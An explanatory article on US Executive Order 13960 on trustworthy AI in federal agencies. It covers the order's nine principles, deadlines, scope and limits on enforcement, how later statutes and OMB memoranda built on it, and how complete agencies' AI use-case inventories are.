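# Executive Order 13960 on Trustworthy AI in the US Federal Government

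## What does the order require, and of whom?

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) sets rules for how civilian federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump signed it on 3 December 2020 under the title "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". Agencies must follow nine principles whenever they design, develop, acquire or use AI. Each agency must also prepare a yearly inventory of its AI use cases, which are the specific ways it uses or plans to use AI. The order places no duties on private companies, although the principles may affect companies that sell AI to agencies through the terms those agencies set.

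An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, so MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, describes such orders as typically short-lived. This one was still in use in July 2025, when the White House described a new order, on the language models that agencies buy, as "Building on Executive Order 13960". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, was responsible for turning the principles in Executive Order 13960 into detailed policy.

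### Origins

Agencies were using AI well before 2020. *Government by Algorithm*, a February 2020 study by researchers at Stanford and New York University, documented 157 use cases at 64 federal agencies (cited in Shepardson, 2020). The researchers thought AI could make public administration more efficient and accurate. They also noted that agencies can use it to deny benefits or make decisions affecting people's rights.

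Trump's earlier AI order, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), launched the American AI Initiative, a national strategy concerned mainly with research funding, access to federal data and computing, technical standards and training. It also directed OMB to write guidance for agencies that regulate AI in the private sector, but it set no rules for the AI systems agencies themselves ran. One of its five guiding principles was to foster public trust in AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values", and the 2020 order repeats that language almost unchanged. The law firm Wiley, in *Administration Releases New Executive Order Directing Federal Agencies on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2020), treated the new order as a follow-up to both the 2019 order and the regulatory guidance, which OMB had only just released.

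The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy helped prepare for the order by convening a summit in September 2019 where agencies compared their uses of AI, according to ASME's *White House Hosts Summit to Explore Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. By the White House's count, more than 175 people from government, industry and academia attended. Lynne Parker, the office's assistant director for AI, led a panel on what agencies had already adopted. GovernmentCIO Media's *Federal AI Initiative Focus in White House Summit* reported that Michael Kratsios, the US Chief Technology Officer, promised there to develop AI in a way that "promotes public trust, protects civil liberties". When Trump signed the order, Kratsios predicted that it would build trust and "drive government modernization", in a statement reprinted in AIwire's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Promoting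 Trustworthy AI* (2020).

Much of the order's content came from national security agencies. In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In July, the intelligence agencies adopted six of their own, which MeriTalk listed as respect for the law and integrity; transparency and accountability; objectivity and equity; human-centred development; security and resilience; and a grounding in science and technology. The order cites both sets and extends the approach to civilian agencies.

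WorkScoop's *White House pushes civilian agencies to use trustworthy AI* reported that the order "borrows heavily" from the Defense Department's and intelligence community's AI principles and identified two additions: "lawful and respectful of our nation's values" and "regularly monitored". Both closely resemble earlier principles. Respect for the law comes first among the intelligence principles, and the Defense Department's "governable" principle, reprinted in AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), already called for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

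Both earlier lists include equity, which in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* means taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". None of the nine civilian principles is called equity, and the word "bias" doesn't appear in the order. The first principle does require agencies to follow civil rights law, so they must avoid discrimination that is already illegal. It is much less clear whether they must also correct a system that makes more mistakes about one group than another without breaking any law.

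### The nine principles

Section 3 of the order begins with the requirement that agencies "shall adhere" to the principles. Section 2 uses the weaker phrase "be guided by," as does the official summary, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020). The wording of the individual principles also alternates between "shall" and "should," and several duties include a qualifying phrase.

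The order's first principle is that AI use be "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values." An agency's use of AI must be consistent with the Constitution and all other applicable law and policy, including on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The order does not qualify this requirement, but agencies already had to obey the law, and the order does not define the nation's values.

The second principle, "purposeful and performance-driven", is partly an instruction to use more AI. Agencies must look for opportunities to use it where the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks" and where they can assess and manage those risks. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services ran an AI pilot that led the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency, to help other agencies review their regulations with AI. An agency accepting that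 help would need some idea of how much staff time it would save and how to catch the software marking a rule as obsolete when people still depend on it. The order provides no method for weighing the benefits against the risks.

Under "accurate, reliable, and effective", agencies must use each system only for the uses for which its developers trained it. For example, if a model flags suspicious claims in one benefit programme, its record there would not justify using it in another programme with different claimants and paperwork. The order states this duty without a qualifier, but it doesn't set a measure, such as the share of false alarms an agency may tolerate.

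The requirement that AI be "safe, secure, and resilient" is also worded unconditionally. It covers ordinary failures and deliberate attacks, including what the order calls "adversarial manipulation", where someone crafts an input to make a system err. A mild example would be grant applicants who discovered which phrases an automated screen rewarded and filled their proposals with them.

The fifth principle, "understandable", is looser. Experts, users and others must be able to understand how a system operates and what it produces, but only "sufficiently" and "as appropriate". It may be enough for forecasters to understand a weather model. When software helps decide a benefits claim, the claimant has a good case for being counted among the "others", but the order leaves that judgement to the agency.

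The "responsible and traceable" principle combines duties of different strength. Agencies must clearly assign human roles and responsibilities and use each system for its intended purpose. They "should" also document the system and its relevant inputs and outputs, but only "as appropriate and to the extent practicable". For example, an agency that uses software to predict when a government vehicle will need repair must settle who decides to pull the vehicle off the road. If the agency keeps no record of the sensor readings behind a missed warning, it can still argue that keeping one was impracticable.

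The seventh principle is that AI should be "regularly monitored". Agencies must regularly test their AI against all the principles, though the order does not set how often. They "should" also maintain a way to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance departs from its intended use. For example, a single test before launch is not enough for wildfire tracking, one of the uses discussed at the 2019 summit, because vegetation and fire seasons change after developers train the model.

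Of the order's principles, transparency has the longest list of exceptions. Agencies must give Congress, the public and other "appropriate stakeholders" the relevant facts about their AI, but only "to the extent practicable" and subject to protections for privacy, sensitive law enforcement information and national security. The principle does not require an agency to tell a person that AI played a part in their case.

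The last principle, "accountable," requires agencies to put appropriate safeguards in place and enforce them, audit and document their own compliance, and train all the staff responsible for AI.

The order mostly qualifies the duties of explanation, documentation and disclosure, which would let outsiders check an agency's work. It does not qualify the accuracy and security requirements in this way, but it sets no threshold or test method for them, so an agency has wide room to decide that it has met them.

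### The machinery and its deadlines

OMB was supposed to supply the missing detail. Section 4 gave OMB's director 180 days to post a "roadmap" of the policies OMB intended to write or revise, with a schedule for public engagement and timelines for finishing them "where appropriate". The order set no deadline for the policies themselves, which OMB issued under later presidents, including the two memoranda on AI use and procurement that the White House (2025) announced in April 2025. In the meantime, OMB's existing rules on information technology still applied to AI, and agencies were to keep using voluntary technical standards developed with industry.

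The order set a firmer timetable for the inventory. The Federal Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), a forum of agencies' senior technology officials, had to publish the criteria and format within 60 days. Agencies then had 180 days to list their current and planned use cases, except classified and sensitive ones, and had to do so again every year. The table converts the order's periods into dates. Where a period begins when an earlier step ends, the date is based on that step taking all the time allowed.

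| Task | Who | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the responsible officials | Each agency | 30 days from signing | 2 January 2021 |
| List interagency forums for agencies to join | CIO Council | 45 days from signing | 17 January 2021 |
| List federal staff rotation programmes | Office of Personnel Management | 45 days from signing | 17 January 2021 |
| Publish the inventory criteria | CIO Council | 60 days from signing | 1 February 2021 |
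| Create an AI track for visiting experts | General Services Administration | 90 days from signing | 3 March 2021 |
| Post the policy roadmap | OMB | 180 days from signing | 1 June 2021 |
| Report on using rotations to add AI expertise | Office of Personnel Management | 180 days from its list | 16 July 2021 |
| Complete the first inventory | Each agency | 180 days from the criteria | 31 July 2021 |
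| Share the inventory with other agencies | Each agency | 60 days from the inventory | 29 September 2021 |
| Publish the inventory | Each agency | 120 days from the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| Approve plans to fix or retire inconsistent AI | Each agency | 120 days from the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| Carry out those plans | Each agency | 180 days from approval | 27 May 2022 |

Only the first three tasks in the table fell due before Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump on 20 January 2021, so almost all the substantive work depended on an administration that had no part in writing the order.

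While compiling the inventory, agencies also had to review the AI they were already running for "any inconsistencies with this order". For each application, they then had to plan either to bring it into line or to retire it. This is the strongest provision in the order because it is the only one that attaches a consequence to failing to meet the principles. Its later steps are weaker. An official designated by the agency approves each plan, and no one outside the agency, including OMB, has to agree. Agencies must then "strive to implement" the plan within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels", so an agency short of money or engineers could miss the deadline without clearly breaching the order. Agencies must publish their inventories, with the usual exceptions for protected information, but the clause does not require them to publish the plans.

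The order also included two measures to address an expected shortage of people in agencies who could do this work, though it created no permanent posts itself. It required the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brings outside technologists into government for a limited term, to add an AI track for experts from industry and academia. It also required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to work out how rotating existing employees between agencies could spread AI skills.

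### Which agencies and which AI

The order takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, but only as a "reference point" that OMB could refine. That statute lists several overlapping kinds of system, including techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task, and software that learns from data. Title 15 of the US Code contains another definition, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Since September 2026 agencies have had to call technology that meets the title 15 definition "Super Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but the renaming did not change the definition.

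Within that definition, the order covers AI that agencies use specifically to carry out their missions, improve decisions or provide the public with a particular benefit. It applies to both old and new systems, whether they stand alone or are part of a larger product. It also covers systems that contractors build for an agency's mission, and the data used to train them.

The order excludes some institutions and some uses of AI. It does not cover the Defense Department, or agencies and offices whose functions lie wholly within the intelligence community. A department such as Homeland Security is therefore covered even though it houses an intelligence office. The order also exempts independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, by excepting the agencies listed in a subsection of title 44 of the US Code rather than by naming them.

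The first use of AI that the order excludes is in defence or national security systems, "in whole or in part". A system can qualify under the statutory definition or "as determined by the agency", so a civilian agency with security functions has a good deal of control over which of its systems the order covers. Excluded systems remain subject to applicable defence and intelligence guidelines.

The order also exempts AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation. Those examples seemed easy to classify in 2020. An office suite with a built-in assistant that can summarize a case file is harder to classify, because the product is common but its use may be central to an agency's decisions. The last exclusion covers research and development, though the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government applications. The Electronic Privacy Information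 Center, a civil liberties group, noted the order's limited scope in the title of its *President Issues Executive Order Regulating Some Government Uses of AI* (2020).

### What enforcement is left

Under Section 10, the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Presidents routinely include this clause, and the 2019 order has it too. A person who loses a benefit because of an unreliable model therefore cannot sue on the ground that the agency violated the third principle. That person may still have a claim under a privacy statute, a civil rights law or the Constitution, which the order does not change. Section 10 also makes the whole order subject to the availability of appropriations, so an agency can cite a lack of funds as a reason for not meeting any of the order's requirements.

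Enforcement depends on the executive branch's own chain of command. A president can press or dismiss the heads of most of the agencies covered, and OMB can turn the principles into instructions that agencies have to follow. These instructions are internal to the executive branch. As Ballotpedia pointed out when Trump signed the order, guidance documents are not legally binding in the way that formally adopted regulations are. The order sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and it gives no auditing role to inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside agencies, or to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

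Public scrutiny is the other source of pressure on agencies. Members of Congress, journalists and advocacy groups can read an agency's inventory and ask about the systems it lists. But the order does not entitle them to see the agency's review of whether a listed system is consistent with the principles, or its plan for fixing a system it found inconsistent.

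## How did Congress and later administrations build on the order, and is it still in force?

Executive Order 13960 appears to be still in force in December 2026. Trump kept it when he revoked his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025, and OMB still cited it as existing policy in December 2025. But most of the detailed rules for agencies come from memoranda that OMB has issued since 2024. Those memoranda are based partly on the order and partly on two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act (2022).

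### The two statutes

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020, 24 days after Trump signed the order. It does not mention the order or list any principles. It required OMB to publish a draft memorandum on AI for comment, then send agencies the final version within 270 days, by 23 September 2021. The memorandum had to cover officials' responsibilities for AI and ways to remove barriers to using it. Congress went further than the president had on bias by also requiring best practices for finding and reducing "discriminatory impact or bias" against legally protected groups.

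Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum at least every two years for a decade. The Act also created an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration to advise agencies, and set it to end after five years, on 27 December 2025.

OMB had still not issued the memorandum when the second statute became law on 23 December 2022. The statute required OMB to "consider" the order's principles when writing the memorandum, a weaker duty than adopting them. OMB also had to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, and the views of outside experts. The statute also copies the order's exception for AI embedded in common commercial products.

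Section 7225 of the 2022 Act put the inventory into statute. OMB must require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned use cases, share it with other agencies and publish it, with exceptions for protected information. This duty covers the independent regulators that the order left out, but not the Defense Department. Congress did not carry over the order's requirement to fix or retire AI that conflicts with the principles, so that requirement still rests only on the order.

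### OMB's first guidance

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which was much broader and covered private developers as well as agencies. Its section on government use directed OMB to issue guidance that would "strengthen the effective and appropriate use of AI" (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements*). Biden left Trump's 2020 order in place, but the coordinating work it had given to a "responsible official" passed to the Chief AI Officer that Biden's order required at each agency.

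OMB published a draft two days later, according to its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. This was the first full guidance on how agencies should use AI, and it came two and a half years after the statutory deadline and more than three years after the order.

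It is unclear whether or when OMB posted the policy roadmap due under the order on 1 June 2021. M-24-10 does not mention one. It cites the two statutes and Biden's order as its basis, and mentions Executive Order 13960 mainly as a source of duties for Chief AI Officers and principles for agencies' own practices.

M-24-10 covered more agencies than either president's order because the statutes define "agency" more broadly. Independent regulators had to follow it. The Defense Department also had to follow it for AI outside national security systems, but did not have to list its use cases individually.

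OMB issued a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, on 24 September 2024. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-24-18 Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes the memorandum's main subjects as collaboration within and between agencies, management of risk and performance, and competition among suppliers. The 2022 Act had given OMB until 23 December 2023 to develop a way to align AI contracts with its guidance.

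### The change of administration

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made American dominance in AI the stated goal. M-24-10 remained in effect after the revocation until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

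M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 as the guidance on AI procurement. MeriTalk reported that the new memo requires agencies to judge early whether a system they are buying is likely to have high-impact uses. In a statement released by the White House, Federal Chief Information Officer Greg Barbaccia blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Despite that criticism, M-25-21 keeps much of the Biden-era structure. Agencies must still have a Chief AI Officer, publish a compliance plan and keep an inventory, and the largest ones also need a governance board and an AI strategy, as before. The important changes are to the rules for riskier systems.

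### Which AI counts as risky

M-24-10 had two risk categories. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

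M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI. The output must again serve as a principal basis for decisions or actions, and these must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
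- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive and classified information

The "principal basis" test is therefore older than M-25-21. M-25-21 made a larger change to the uses that OMB presumes to be risky. M-24-10 had two lists of such uses, with 28 entries in total, and applied a looser test under which AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. M-25-21 has one list of 15 entries and presumes risk only when AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. An agency can argue that the presumption does not apply because its AI is not a principal basis.

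For example, a tool might score benefit claims for signs of fraud and pass the highest scores to an investigator. Fraud detection in government services is on both memoranda's lists. The score would significantly influence the outcome, so under M-24-10 the agency had to treat the tool as rights-impacting unless its Chief AI Officer determined otherwise. Under M-25-21, the agency has a better argument that the tool isn't high-impact, because it can argue that the investigator's own findings are the principal basis for any decision. The investigator's involvement isn't enough by itself, though, since AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

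M-25-21 also makes it easier to take a listed use out of the category. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. According to the memorandum's main text, agencies give OMB these determinations on request, but according to its summary table, they report them directly. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

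The new list omits voting infrastructure, industrial emissions, emotion detection, the monitoring of students and recommendations about child custody. Some of these uses could still meet the general definition, but agencies no longer presume that they do.

### What agencies must do about it

M-24-10 set nine minimum practices for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 sets seven for all high-impact AI:

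1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and possible harm while the system is in use.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

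The impact assessment now includes the independent evaluation, which M-24-10 treated as a separate practice. The reviewer still must not have helped develop the system, but can work for the same agency. The assessment must also include a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

Most of the practices OMB deleted served people outside the agency. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as the denial of a benefit, and to offer a human alternative to the AI where practicable. OMB kept neither requirement in M-25-21. It did extend appeal rights to cover AI that affects safety, but people who don't know that an agency used AI have less reason to ask for a review.

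M-24-10 also required agencies to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. They had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity, so they generally had to correct even lawful disparities. The 2020 order had left open whether agencies had to do this. M-25-21 does not require agencies to correct lawful disparities, but they must describe any data they use about protected groups, address unlawful discrimination and monitor for possible violations of civil rights law.

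M-25-21 loosens several other duties. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year, with renewed testing in real-world conditions, whereas M-25-21 requires periodic review "where feasible". Agencies no longer have to consult affected communities or confirm that a system's expected benefits outweigh its risks, a requirement worded much like the order's second principle.

The rules on waivers barely changed. A Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a specific system only after finding in writing that following it would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary.

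M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots. M-24-10 had encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stage of testing, but its testing exemption generally did not cover real-world use. Under M-25-21, a pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. Agencies must still let people opt in and out when possible and apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could affect many real cases before the full safeguards apply.

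The Chief AI Officer's job has also changed. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), a fact sheet on the new memoranda, describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They still oversee compliance, but agencies must let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks. This puts decisions closer to the people who know the system, though the officials deciding may also be the ones who most want to launch it.

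Both memoranda require an agency to stop using AI that does not comply. M-24-10 set a deadline of 1 December 2024, and OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place.

### How much of the order became a working rule

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments", tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures. M-25-21 does this much more fully for some of the order's nine principles than for others. Except for the inventory and the Chief AI Officer, the rules in the table apply only to high-impact AI.

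| Principle in the order | Main rule in M-25-21 | Operational rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Assess effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | For legality, but not for "values" |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | State expected benefits and costs | Partly: benefits need not outweigh risks |
| Accurate, reliable and effective | Test before deployment; check that data suit the purpose | Yes, without a set accuracy level |
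| Safe, secure and resilient | Monitor performance and security; add a fail-safe where practicable | Yes |
| Understandable | Train operators to interpret outputs | For operators only |
| Responsible and traceable | Document the system; name the official who accepts the risk | Yes |
| Regularly monitored | Test and review periodically; stop non-compliant use | Yes, without a set interval |
| Transparent | Publish the inventory and summaries of waivers | Partly: no notice to people affected |
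| Accountable | Provide internal review, human oversight and appeals | Yes, without an outside auditor |

For AI that is not high-impact, agencies have little more to go on than the principles as the order words them.

### Separate principles for language models

In July 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, added two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

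The first of these is close to the 2020 order's accuracy principle, but ideological neutrality has no counterpart among that order's nine principles. The 2020 principles govern how agencies design, buy and use AI. The newer ones describe the product, and agencies impose them on suppliers through contracts.

OMB issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, in M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Agencies must request the supplier's acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guidance and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

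Government Executive (2025) reported that the memorandum prompts agencies to evaluate and modify existing contracts. Under its text, agencies "should" make the changes only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized this weak scrutiny of existing contracts and the reliance on suppliers to evaluate themselves. The text also largely supports the second criticism, because agencies may request the results of a supplier's own bias tests, but M-26-04 does not require them to run independent tests.

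### Is the order still in force?

OMB memorandum M-25-21 is the strongest evidence that the order survived the change of administration. In it, OMB lists the order among the laws and policies behind the memorandum, requires agencies to align their internal policies with the order, and requires their AI to be trustworthy "in accordance with Executive Order 13960". OMB also tasked the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates agencies' work on AI, with advancing the order's principles.

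That passage places the principles in Section 6 of the order, but they are in Section 3. Section 6 covers coordination between agencies, which probably explains the mistake. M-25-21 also gives the wrong section number for its own definition of high-impact AI, so these look like drafting errors rather than deliberate changes. In December 2025, OMB again listed the order among "existing directives and policies" in M-26-04.

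Agencies and their watchdogs were still applying the M-25-21 framework in the second half of 2026. In August, the Office of Personnel Management advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed a governance board and better classification of its high-impact AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

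The effect of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order dated 29 September, is the least certain point. The change of terminology that Giella described would not by itself amend or revoke the 2020 order, but the new order may or may not alter it in some other way.

If a president revoked Executive Order 13960 now, agencies would still have to keep AI inventories under the 2022 Act and apply the minimum practices under M-25-21. The nine principles would no longer bind them, which matters most for AI that is not high-impact. Agencies would also no longer have to fix or retire AI that conflicts with the principles. OMB's statutory duty to consider the principles would probably remain, because the Act cites their published text and sets no expiry date for that duty.

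The yearly inventory will become easier to cancel in 2028 unless Congress extends Section 7225. That section required OMB to act within 60 days of the Act's passage and "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years", which runs to about 21 February 2028. After that, the inventory would depend on the 2020 order and OMB's memorandum, both of which an administration could withdraw without a vote in Congress. The AI in Government Act would still require OMB to issue guidance and agencies to publish compliance plans, but it does not mention inventories.

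The order would then be the only presidential or statutory provision that directly requires most civilian agencies to produce an inventory. It exempts independent regulators, so only OMB's memorandum would require them to produce one.

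## How do the inventories work, and how complete are they?

Civilian agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases in their inventories for 2025, about five times as many as for 2023. Part of that growth comes from changes in what agencies report. The inventories are the fullest public record of the government's AI use, but a poor measure of its extent. Agencies can report common uses collectively and withhold sensitive ones, and auditors have found systems that agencies should have listed but didn't.

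### One use case in the 2025 inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the 2025 inventory and cites the 2020 order, the 2022 Act and M-25-21 as sources of the duty to report. Suppose, for example, that a benefits agency is piloting software that reads claimants' emails, ranks them by urgency and drafts replies.

The agency first has to decide whether the software belongs in its inventory. It does because the agency is using AI to deliver a service, and it would even if it came built into the agency's email program. Agencies must list uses at four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. As under the order, they leave out national security systems and research. But they must include research if it aims to produce an application for the agency, if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or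 if an approved agreement exists to move it into operations. An agency that is unsure should "err on the side of inclusion".

The agency then decides whether to report the software individually or collectively. OMB lists 20 common uses that agencies may report collectively, such as transcribing meetings, writing computer code and unlocking phones by facial recognition. The list also includes sorting incoming email and drafting documents, so the agency could cover its software by certifying on a form that it uses AI for those two purposes. The public would not learn that the emails came from people waiting for benefits. The agency cannot report the software collectively if its use is high-impact, which it might be if the ranking largely determines who waits longest for a payment.

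OMB says it uses collective reporting because listing every instance of off-the-shelf AI would be "impracticable", while omitting these uses altogether would not satisfy the statute. As a result, some of the most widespread AI in government is described only briefly. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to an OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Department of Energy (DOE) includes estimated licence counts in its collective list, which gives readers some idea of scale, but OMB's guidance does not mention such counts.

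If the agency reports the software individually, it may have to complete up to 23 fields. They cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits and outputs, its stage, the vendor, the data behind it, and whether it involves personal information or uses demographic variables. Nine more fields cover safeguards such as testing and appeals, but they apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed, not to pilots.

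The form is shorter than the 2024 form. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* reports that OMB dropped questions about contract identifiers and training documentation. OMB also dropped questions about safeguards that M-25-21 had removed, such as notice to the people affected. The additions include the vendor's name and a link to any published privacy assessment.

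The agency had to send its entry to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish it on its website in a machine-readable file by 28 January 2026. OMB had originally set deadlines of 4 November and 2 December but postponed them because of a 43-day government shutdown. Some agencies still published late. EPA, the environmental regulator, released its inventory on 10 February and issued revised files in April and May.

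An agency may withhold a use case from the public list, though not from OMB, if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. OMB cites the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the main law on public access to federal records, as an example. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It can't withhold a use case just because the public never uses the software directly, or to hide inefficiency, illegality or an embarrassing mistake. When the agency stops using the software, it must list the use case as retired in the next inventory, after which it can drop the entry.

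OMB published its instructions for the previous year, *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), but it initially circulated the 2025 instructions only inside the government, starting on 27 June. FedScoop obtained them independently. In early 2026, FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that there was still no public guidance, so outsiders had no official text to check agencies' lists against while they were being compiled. OMB appears to have released the instructions later, since its results page, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, came to refer readers to a folder of reporting instructions.

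### The early record

Many agencies published no inventory at first. In October and November 2022, about a year after the first inventories were due, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public documents by hand for inventories from up to 220 agencies. They reported in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) that nearly half had not published one, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning.

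They also divided the 2019 and 2020 orders and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements, and could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of them. Stanford HAI's white paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) had reported the same main results. They could not detect steps that agencies did not announce, so actual compliance may have been higher. Many of the 45 requirements also have nothing to do with inventories or the 2020 order.

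Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. It was unclear which agencies had to file, and an agency with no inventory might have had no AI or might never have looked for any. The 2025 guidance separates these two cases by requiring agencies that don't use AI to post a notice saying so.

Large agencies did better at filing inventories, but their data were often incomplete or wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, and the other three reported none. Only about 200 uses were in operation. Five agencies gave full information for every entry, while 15 had gaps or errors, such as entries that omitted the stage of development. Two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

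In April 2026, GAO still listed 31 of its 35 recommendations as open, including all 15 recommendations to correct agencies' inventories. Its notes on the agencies' progress date from 2024, however, so GAO may not have assessed the later inventories. Another ten open recommendations concern the order's requirement that agencies plan how to fix or retire AI that conflicts with it. At the time of the audit, ten agencies, including Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, had not completed these plans.

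One of the four closed recommendations concerned the policy roadmap that Executive Order 13960 required OMB to post by June 2021. OMB argued that Biden's Executive Order 14110 had superseded this requirement, and in July 2024 GAO accepted the actions and deadlines in Biden's order as a substitute. OMB had therefore probably never posted its own roadmap.

### Why 2025 has two growth rates

The White House's consolidated list for 2023 contained 710 use cases, fewer than GAO had counted for fiscal year 2022. Agencies are unlikely to have abandoned so many uses in a year, so the drop more likely reflects differences in what they reported or published.

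In December 2024, FedScoop reported an initial total of 1,757 AI use cases for that year. More agencies then filed, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* gave a total of 2,133 as of 23 January 2025.

| Inventory | Agencies | Use cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 |
| 2024, first total | 37 | 1,757 |
| 2024, revised total | 41 | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 |

Estimates of growth in 2025 differ because they use different totals for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* compared the 2025 total of 3,611 with the first 2024 total and reported an increase of 105 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, used the revised 2024 total and found an increase of 69 percent. The lower figure is better because the higher one counts late filings for 2024 as growth in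 2025.

GovExec counted 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings counted 41. The extra agencies may have filed only a collective list or a notice that they did not use AI.

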